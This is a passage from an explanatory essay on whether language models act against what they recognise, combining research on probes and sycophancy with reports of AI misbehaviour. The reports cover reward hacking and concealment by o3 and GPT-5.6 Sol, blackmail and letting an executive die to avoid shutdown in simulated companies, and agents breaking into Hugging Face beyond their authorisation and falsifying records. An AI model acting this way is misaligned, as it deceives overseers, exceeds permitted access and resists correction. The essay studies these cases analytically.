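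A rule such as "use only this method" forbids particular actions, and an agent usually needs no further skill to obey it. The models that ordered stock, by contrast, had to calculate the orders. An agent that breaks such a rule may have overlooked it, for example because it appeared many pages earlier. The agent may also have considered the rule and reinterpreted it so that the action seemed allowed, as chat models often did in the traces that led them to comply with harmful requests. Or it may have concluded that the rule forbade the action and acted anyway.

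Overriding is the clearest knowing-doing gap, and it requires the most specific evidence. The agent has to state that the action is forbidden or unwanted before or while it acts. An answer it gives afterwards may be a judgement it made only because someone asked. If the agent also argues that the rule doesn't apply, the case is closer to reinterpretation.

### Cheating on programming tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has reported many cases of agents exploiting flaws in the way it scores their work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed, and prevented the software from timing it properly.

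o3 did something of this kind in 0.7% of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could usually read the scoring code, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR found some of these cases with another model's help and then checked them by hand, but it warned that it had probably missed others.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did match what the user wanted, so it may not have recognized any conflict in those cases. Even the "no" answers came after the plan, so they show that o3 could judge the plan correctly, but not that it did so while planning.

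In another test, METR added different instructions to the prompt for one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still proposed to exploit the scoring in most runs. It also did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

These results make it less likely that o3 simply lacked the rule, but o3 could still have reinterpreted it. METR suggests that models may treat such tasks as a game where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, and it acknowledges that the prompt about scientists was somewhat contrived. o3 also wrote openly in its code comments that the program returned the answer already computed for the scorer, but it did not call this forbidden. The evidence that o3 overrode the rule is therefore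 suggestive, and it would be stronger if o3 had written in its trace that the plan was cheating and then carried it out.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment", also published in June 2025, come closer to showing this. According to NDTV, the researchers let models from several developers send emails on their own and gave them access to sensitive information, then tested whether the models would act against the companies using them. In the best-known scenario, a model was due to be wiped at 5 p.m. and had evidence that an executive was having an affair. It could threaten to reveal it unless he cancelled the wipe.

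VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, described in FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, the executive planning to replace the model was in a room where he would die without help, and several models cancelled the alert that could have saved him.

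The researchers wrote that the models "acknowledged the ethical constraints and yet still went ahead with harmful actions", as quoted by FOX 29. A model that calls blackmail unethical and then sends the threat has acted against its own objection. However, the blackmail rates don't measure how often a model that objects goes on to blackmail, because they include any runs in which the model raised no objection.

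Critics objected that the situations were artificial. Fortune (2025) described an earlier blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 as "fictional and highly contrived", with the model given survival-like goals and denied ethical options. This is a serious reason not to use the rates to predict what models do at work. A model that treats the emails as a story may also write both the ethical doubt and the blackmail because they suit the plot, and the doubt would then be weak evidence that it had recognized a real wrong. But the model may still be overriding its ethical doubt, since it could also decline to blackmail a fictional executive.

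The rates are out of date for Anthropic's own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed its training after these tests, and Anthropic says no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Anthropic also found that training on prompts very similar to the evaluation's could greatly reduce blackmail without improving behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. A perfect score on the old scenarios is therefore limited evidence of how a model treats other rules, although Anthropic reports that its newer models have kept improving on the broader assessment too.

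*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies of other failures, in which newer models acting as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers.

### More cheating, and some concealment

Cheating on METR's tasks continued after o3. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

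GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its ability reliably. METR usually estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

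These figures measure how much cheating affected the scores, but they don't show whether the model registered that it was breaking rules. METR's account of the evaluation doesn't report GPT-5.6 Sol saying that its methods were disallowed. METR does say that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents that included the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Concealment suggests that a model has registered that someone would object, but training could also have rewarded replies that leave out whatever lowers a score. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the model overlooked, reinterpreted or overrode the rules in these cases.

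### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote

The best evidence of overriding comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning traces. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the transcripts over six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

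In the test, each agent received a program with a specified security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. The instructions made clear that it should use only this flaw and that any other approach would fail. The test's developers did not intend any of the tasks to be impossible, but they estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared ideas on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

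In many of the traces, agents stated that the attack was not authorised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that attacking external infrastructure was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The second is a clear case of overriding, because the agent identified the limit and gave two reasons to continue without claiming that the limit didn't apply. METR's researchers searched a sample of transcripts for signs that agents had recognised the attack was not authorised. They found many such statements, and no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

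The agents' attempts to deceive the scoring system indicate that they had also registered the rule about the specified flaw. Within hours they had a way to work out the hidden data without solving their tasks. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to make the answers appear legitimate. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record, all in small-scale tests. The rule influenced what these agents did, but they treated it as an obstacle to a passing score.

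Agents that recognized a problem sometimes did hold back. One identified another agent's activity as malicious and declined to take part. One continued the attack but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers, citing "huge ethical risks" in METR's paraphrase of its trace. A third asked the message board whether it could email a private dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the third agent complied. METR concludes that ethical concerns rarely made a material difference. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

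METR doesn't say what share of the agents that recognised the limit went on to attack, so we can't calculate how often agents broke a limit they knew about. The search for statements about scope covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The full dataset included only agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Any agent that considered cheating but stopped before it reached the board would be missing, which makes overriding the limit look more common than it was among all the agents.

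The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI limited how many passages they could quote, so several traces appear only in paraphrase. The two statements about scope quoted above are verbatim and are clear without the surrounding analysis.

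It is less clear whose instructions the agents were following by then. They received requests and assignments from one another on the message board, and METR says they may have taken these as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. A classifier found that 25 of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour had cited an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons. Some agents, including the one that asked about the email, also treated the board as an authority that could give permission. An agent that follows such an assignment after writing that the user has not authorised the attack still overrides the user's limit, but it may have considered the rule and mistakenly put another agent's request above the user's.

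## Does decodable information show that a model knows?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was not authorised, so their own words are the evidence. When a model writes no such statement, researchers usually rely on probes. A probe shows what information an observer can extract from the model, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, a doctor can find high cholesterol in a patient's blood sample without the patient knowing about it.

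The probe may even compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

### Controls for what the probe learns

Hewitt and Liang measured this risk with ELMo, a 2018 language model. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. Then they built a control task by randomly giving every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it appears. No rule of English explains these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

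| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task. But the largest network can also memorise an arbitrary labelling almost perfectly, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason most probes in later work are linear.

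Researchers disagree about how to read a control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe. Its own method scored 74.48% on such a task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That overstates the evidence when the label correlates with some other real feature, because random tags only test for memorisation.

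Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a case of this from their earlier work. Other researchers had built probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not learned to detect truth.

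If a probe could score well by detecting a known rival feature, its control has to preserve the link between that feature and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a patch will succeed when its activations are copied from a given position in a chain of thought. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the activations and success. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

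### Hard questions and hurried answers

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be right may instead be detecting how difficult the question is. Di Cicco's probe for faulty code, for instance, may only have detected hard tasks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this explanation on a small model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe read the activations for the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be right. The test included only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a prediction from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens.

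On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the comparison, such as prompt length and the number of steps in the proof. With these facts, the prediction that ignored the activations reached 0.681, and the probe reached 0.683. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement just included zero. Facts about the question therefore predict success about as well as the activations do. Kirin does not determine how much of the probe's signal is difficulty.

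Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the prediction without activations. But a classifier using only the words in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%. In most pairs the wrong answer also came sooner than the right one, and in a larger set of pairs the probe did little better than chance when the wrong answer didn't come sooner. The probe may mostly detect that the model is moving quickly to an answer. If so, it would be misleading to say that the model knows it is about to be wrong, even though the probe's prediction is often correct. The same comparison on school mathematics problems gave 53%, which is too close to chance to be conclusive.

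### Hazards in 400 patient cases

Similar doubts apply to *Interpretability without actionability*, which reported a 53-point gap between what Qwen 2.5 7B knows about medical hazards and what it does. A physician wrote 200 of the study's 400 cases, and the other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians agreed on which cases described a hazard. Qwen assessed each case as a triage assistant, and software counted a reply as flagging a hazard if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

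Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and 40 of the 256 harmless cases. The 53-point figure subtracts this detection rate from the probe's AUROC of 0.982, which is a different kind of measure. The real size of the gap depends on how many hazards the probe would catch if it raised as many false alarms as Qwen.

The paper does not report this figure, but its other results set a minimum. The probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, which means it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144, or 89.6%, and even if all 15 were false alarms, it raised fewer than Qwen's 40. At Qwen's rate of false alarms, the probe would therefore catch at least 89.6% of the hazards, so the gap is at least 44 points.

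However, the probe may have been detecting whether the physician wrote a case rather than whether it was hazardous. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A rule that flags everything the physician wrote would catch 91.7% of the hazards and have an AUROC of about 0.83. Invented cases probably differ from real messages in style and length, which a probe could easily detect. The paper reports no control for this.

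The published counts limit how much the source can explain, because the source can't help a probe distinguish two cases by the same physician. The table gives the probe's worst possible result in each cell, calculated from its 15 errors.

| | Hazards flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **All 400 cases: Qwen's replies** | 45.1% | 15.6% |
| **All 400 cases: probe** | at least 89.6% | at most 5.9% |
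| **All 400 cases: rule based on source** | 91.7% | 26.6% |
| **Physician's 200 cases: Qwen's replies** | 47.0% | 32.4% |
| **Physician's 200 cases: probe** | at least 88.6% | at most 22.1% |
| **Physician's 200 cases: rule based on source** | 100% | 100% |

Among the physician's cases, the probe was still far more accurate than Qwen's replies, so it must have detected more than the source of each message. The real messages don't support the same conclusion, because only 12 of them contained a hazard and the probe could have missed all 12.

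Even so, the gap may be weaker evidence about Qwen than it seems. In each round of testing, the probe had learned the physicians' threshold from 320 labelled cases, while Qwen had only its instructions. Of the 132 hazards the physician wrote, 37 concerned privacy or whether a patient was keeping to a prescription. Qwen could have answered many of these sensibly without telling anyone to call a doctor.

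The phrase search also missed some good replies, such as advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined search, Qwen's detection rate rises from 45.1% to 72.9%. The minimum gap then shrinks to about 17 points, unless the refined search finds far fewer false alarms.

The probe also did nearly as well at the earliest layer the researchers tested (AUROC 0.964) as at layer 23. Qwen has done very little processing by then, so most of the information the probe uses may be in the wording of the messages. A text-only classifier, like the one in Kirin's study, would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

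### Four attempts to correct the missed hazards

If Qwen had registered the hazards but failed to act on them, strengthening the right signal should have made it act. The same study tried four interventions on two models, and none corrected more than a minority of the errors.

The first used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. For the second, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses activations as many features. They then fixed 20 hazard-related features in Qwen at the levels typical of detected hazards. For the third and fourth, they averaged Qwen's activations separately for the hazards it had detected and those it had missed, then added the difference to its activations at layer 22 or 23. The table shows the best results.

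| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features fixed at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, changing random concepts worked about as well as changing the relevant ones, so the corrections were probably a side effect of disturbing the model. Fixing the features in Qwen changed nothing. The paper suggests that later layers compensated for the change, but fixing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have failed for some technical reason.

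The last two interventions did better. But at a lower strength, a random direction did about as well as the one at layer 23, and the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the highest strength. The table also covers only hazards, so it doesn't show whether Qwen flagged more harmless messages.

The paper concludes that these methods can't reliably turn near-perfect internal knowledge into correct behaviour. But the last two interventions followed the difference between detected and missed hazards, rather than strengthening the signal the probe had found, which separated hazards from harmless cases. The two directions at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50. The results therefore leave open whether Qwen uses the hazard signal.

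The study also claims that Qwen "knows that it knows", because a classifier could use its activations to distinguish detected hazards from missed ones, with an AUROC of 0.814. A simpler explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of hazard. If Qwen mostly caught emergencies and missed privacy problems, for example, the classifier could separate the groups by topic.

### Comparing payoffs

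In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) respond to the objection that a model may not use what a probe decodes. They ask how much better the model could have done with that information. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each played a repeated game in which both players chose A or B. The prompt listed the payoffs and all past moves, and the opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer.

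A probe read an estimate of this probability from the model's activations just before it moved. The best response to the estimate is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} b(a')\,u(a,a')$$

where $b(a')$ is the estimated probability that the opponent plays $a'$, and $u(a,a')$ is what the model earns by playing $a$ against it. In an invented example, A earns 9 points against A and 2 against B, while B earns 4 against A and 6 against B. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, playing A earns 6.9 points on average and playing B earns 4.6, so the best response is A.

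Playing the best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play.

This comparison does not depend on whether the model uses the probe's direction, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the moves and payoffs in the prompt, without any activations. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because the strategy is close to the share of past moves that were A. The payoff test therefore shows that the prompt contained enough information to play better, and a person could have found that information by counting moves. For two harder quantities, including the game's equilibrium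 (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), the simple predictor stayed near chance while the probe did much better. This is good evidence that the activations contain something the model worked out, but the payoff test didn't use those quantities.

The researchers found the same gap when they asked the model for its estimate instead of decoding one, so objections to probes don't apply to this result. They asked after the same game history, which makes this a closer match than the separate NetHack quiz, though the model may have formed the estimate only because they asked.

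These are less clearly knowing-doing gaps, because the models may have lacked the skill to turn an estimate into a move. They had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out the calculation. When the researchers put the decoded estimate into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot, but their payoffs did not consistently rise. If the information had merely failed to reach the decision, stating it in the prompt should have raised their payoffs. With OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three, as one would expect if the calculation were the difficulty.

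Some of the errors came specifically from the models' preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded estimate, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, they gave B a much lower probability that varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter and not its place in the list. Here something irrelevant did seem to outweigh information available to the model. Steering the decoded estimate moved the models' choices closer to the intended ones in around 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

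Sobotka and colleagues call the decoded estimates "internal beliefs", but they define the term as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract. They argue that every part of the model that reads the residual stream starts by taking a weighted sum of it, so the next layer could use anything a linear probe can extract. But a model's activations contain a lot of readable information that has no bearing on its next move. By this definition, a model could have a belief that never influences anything it does, which is not what most people mean by "belief".

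### When is a representation a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose stricter standards for counting a representation inside a model as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of these to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that what a probe decodes is mostly true on questions where the model ought to be right. Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together. If a model's activations mark "Paris is in France" as true, they should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change how it is marked. Coherence alone does not show belief, because a probe that tracked "most Westerners think so" could give answers about as consistent as one that tracked truth. Uniformity means that the same method of decoding works across subjects. The probes for wrong answers that did poorly on new kinds of task do not meet this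 condition.

Use means that the model tends to draw on the representation when it generates text. To test this, a researcher can change the representation and see whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on it. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

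Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss three criteria that Harding (2023) proposed for representations of grammar. Two of these, information and use, correspond roughly to their own criteria of accuracy and use. The third is that the activations must be able to misrepresent. Suppose a harmless message mentions an overdose in a film. If the probe classifies it as hazardous and the model advises the writer to call an ambulance, the model has misrepresented the message. If the probe classifies it as hazardous but the model's behaviour never reflects this, the simpler conclusion is that the probe responds to the word "overdose". Herrmann and Levinstein consider this criterion redundant for beliefs, since anything that represents truth can label a false claim as true.

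By these standards, the hazard signal in Qwen is accurate, at least on the physician's cases. The study did not test whether the signal survives negation ("the patient has no chest pain") or extends to a kind of hazard missing from the probe's training, and it did not settle whether the model uses the signal. The evidence is stronger for the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. Adding this direction changed the models' judgements, and persuasive rewording could lower it for harmful requests. These results seem to show both use and misrepresentation, although the direction differed somewhat between kinds of harm.

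The standard of use also limits how large a knowing-doing gap can be. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model tends to use the representation, so it can sometimes fail to act on a belief. They also note that a system's output depends on more than its beliefs, since an honest system and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would write different things. But if a model almost never acts on some decoded information, in any task, there is little reason to call it a belief. A very large gap is therefore evidence that the model did not know, unless the information clearly influences the model elsewhere.

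Beliefs may also need to be stable over time, though Herrmann and Levinstein leave this open. At first, the decoded estimates of the opponent's type in Sobotka and colleagues' games changed roughly as probability theory requires. By the tenth round, the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. A model may therefore have something like a belief early in a conversation that becomes much less orderly later.

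### Is it weakness of will?

Philosophers call it weakness of will when a person freely and intentionally acts against her own judgement about what is best, for example by taking a cigarette she judges she should refuse. Most of the cases called knowing-doing gaps in language models lack something necessary for a comparison with weakness of will, although the phrase suggests one.

A model can carry a decodable hazard signal without having judged what to do. Qwen may register that a message describes a drug interaction without registering that it should tell someone to call a doctor. When a user's opinion changes which answer a model retrieves, the model may no longer have a contrary judgement to act against. The Hugging Face agent that called the attack outside its scope went on to write "We should continue", so it broke a rule it had recognised but acted on its final judgement.

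The closest parallel to weakness of will is in the reasoning traces that Kakkar and colleagues labelled as refusal suppression, where a model writes that it ought to refuse and then continues. But weakness of will implies a competing desire, such as the craving for a cigarette, and a trace that changes course is not evidence of such a desire.

Many of the other cases look more like slips. A slip requires knowledge that would normally guide the action, but no inner conflict. For example, someone who types an old password out of habit knows the new one and isn't tempted to use the old one. The models' preference for the letter A is this kind of failure, and GPT-4o's habit of eating rotten food in NetHack may be too. A slip is the better comparison unless a model has stated what it should do and then done something else.

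### What each kind of evidence supports

The claims in this table run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts the label on new examples from the same collection. | An observer with labelled examples can extract information about the label from the activations. |
| The probe also beats controls for source, length and difficulty, and a classifier that reads only the text. | The model's processing has made the information easier to extract than it was in the text. |
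| The probe still works on negated, reworded and unfamiliar examples. | The activations track the property itself, or something very close to it. |
| The model gives the right answer to a separate question. | The model can recognise the matter when asked, but may not have done so when it acted. |
| Acting on the model's decoded or stated estimate would have earned more. | The model had information that supported a better choice, but may have lacked the skill to use it. |
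| Changing the signal changes the model's judgement as expected, and random changes of the same size do not. | The model can use the information. |
| The signal is present in the cases that went wrong, and strengthening it there corrects them. | The model had probably registered the information, which had too little influence on the output. |
| The model states what it should do in the same output, could easily do it, and does something else. | The model has a knowing-doing gap in that case, whatever the activations contain. |

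## Why would recognition fail to govern the reply?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has given away his dog and asks for help with his will. The chatbot's reply only explains how wills work. But when a researcher shows the same model his message and asks what the message suggests about him, the model answers that he may be planning suicide.

This invented case has at least five possible explanations. The model may be better at judging messages than at writing replies to them. Training may have rewarded it for doing what users ask. Its activations may encode the sign of risk in a form that the layers composing the reply don't use. An emotional conversation may have moved the model away from the character its developer trained. Or a plain answer about wills may meet the model's learned standard for a good reply, in which case there was no lapse. More than one of these can apply to the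 same reply.

### Judging and writing as separate skills

A model only has to choose between a few labels to judge a message, but it has to write a whole reply one token at a time. It may learn the two skills from different examples, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that its replies match its judgments.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) measures agreement between a model's writing and its judging by having it write something, such as a funnier version of a sentence, and then asking it whether it succeeded. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *RankAlign*, correlating a model's scores as a writer with its scores as a judge across a whole set of candidate answers. They found a large gap between the two in question answering, tasks about word meanings and next-word prediction.

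Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. A model asked to name an even number should judge both 4 and 18 correct, but it can't give both a high probability when it answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore counts a model as consistent if it writes only answers that it judges correct, however it divides the probability among them.

We might expect judging an answer to be easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that learning the boundary between good and bad answers is generally easier than learning to produce the full range of answers. For many problems, as with a sudoku, checking a solution also takes far less work than finding it. In *UQ* (2025), models' ability to judge answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them, though the trend became noisier when the researchers added two more models. The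 models that answered better were not always better judges, which suggests that the skills are partly separate.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models can also have the opposite gap, producing impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. The paper's support for this varied with the task. So a model that writes well about grief may still misjudge a message from someone who is grieving.

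If recognizing a problem and responding well to it are separate skills, that would explain why the models playing chess lost despite expert knowledge and why the models managing stock ordered the wrong amounts. The gap should then grow as the reply gets harder to write, and shrink when the model only has to choose between finished replies. A better reply after a small change that taught the model nothing, such as a reminder to consider the user's safety, would count against this explanation.

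Inability is a poor explanation of compliance with harmful requests, because refusing takes little skill. It also fits badly with one result from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The best model gave 84.6% of the safety disclaimers that clinicians had asked for, and the median model gave 8.3%. The paper doesn't identify why most models leave disclaimers out, but inability seems unlikely because a disclaimer takes only a sentence or two to write.

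### What training rewarded

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the model learns to produce the kind that wins. If agreeable replies win too often, the model may learn to agree with a claim it still registers as false.

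An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), found that people favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, all else equal. The researchers described pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset by 23 features and used these to predict which reply people had preferred. Their predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs.

How much such a preference changes a model depends partly on what the model did before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change for an idealised form of preference training. If a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability $p$ before training, the probability changes by

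$$\Delta = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the replies that agree and $m_0$ is the average over those that don't, where $r$ is a reply's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. $Z$ is the average over all replies. If $m_1$ is 2 and $m_0$ is 1, a model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 46% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2%. This training therefore does the most harm when the model already agreed fairly often. A model that rarely agreed is not fully protected, because if $m_1$ were 100, its rate would rise from 1% to about 50%.

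More recent work finds the human preference for agreement weaker and less consistent than the early result suggested. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade replies in three preference datasets by how far they agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

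| User's claim | HH-RLHF (paid raters) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| **Valid factual claims** | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| **Invalid moral or interpersonal claims** | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Part of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreement with valid claims. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. A model trained on those votes could learn to take a user's side in a quarrel even when it recognizes that she was wrong.

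Preference training may also get too much of the blame. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of their training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Another measured social sycophancy, such as unwarranted validation or acceptance of a doubtful premise, in replies to people seeking advice.

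| Test and model | Before assistant training | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives up correct answers: SmolLM3 3B** | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| **Gives up correct answers: OLMo 3 7B** | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| **Gives up correct answers: Tülu 3 8B** | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| **Social sycophancy: SmolLM3 3B** | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
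| **Social sycophancy: OLMo 3 7B** | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| **Social sycophancy: Tülu 3 8B** | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The models gave up correct answers most often before any assistant training. Social sycophancy was well below its final level until the models were trained on example conversations. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, which include a third test on matters of opinion, by 4.2 points on average. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

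Human preferences may still have had an indirect effect, because many of the example conversations were written by other models that had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence, and their three models are small. But the results suggest that a model can learn by imitation to validate users, before it goes through any preference training of its own.

If training causes the gap, it should change the reply and leave the recognition in place. Pandey's training against sycophancy and Zhao and colleagues' training against refusals both did roughly this. A gap that was just as large before the training in question would count against the explanation. By that test, neither training on example conversations nor preference training can be the original source of the tendency to give up correct answers in these three models.

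### Information that the reply does not draw on

A model can carry information in its activations that never reaches the computation behind the reply. The most detailed work on which information a model can put to use is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied Anthropic's Claude models with a new method, the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it turns the vector at an intermediate layer into a ranking of words, but it first estimates what the remaining layers would do to that vector:

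$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

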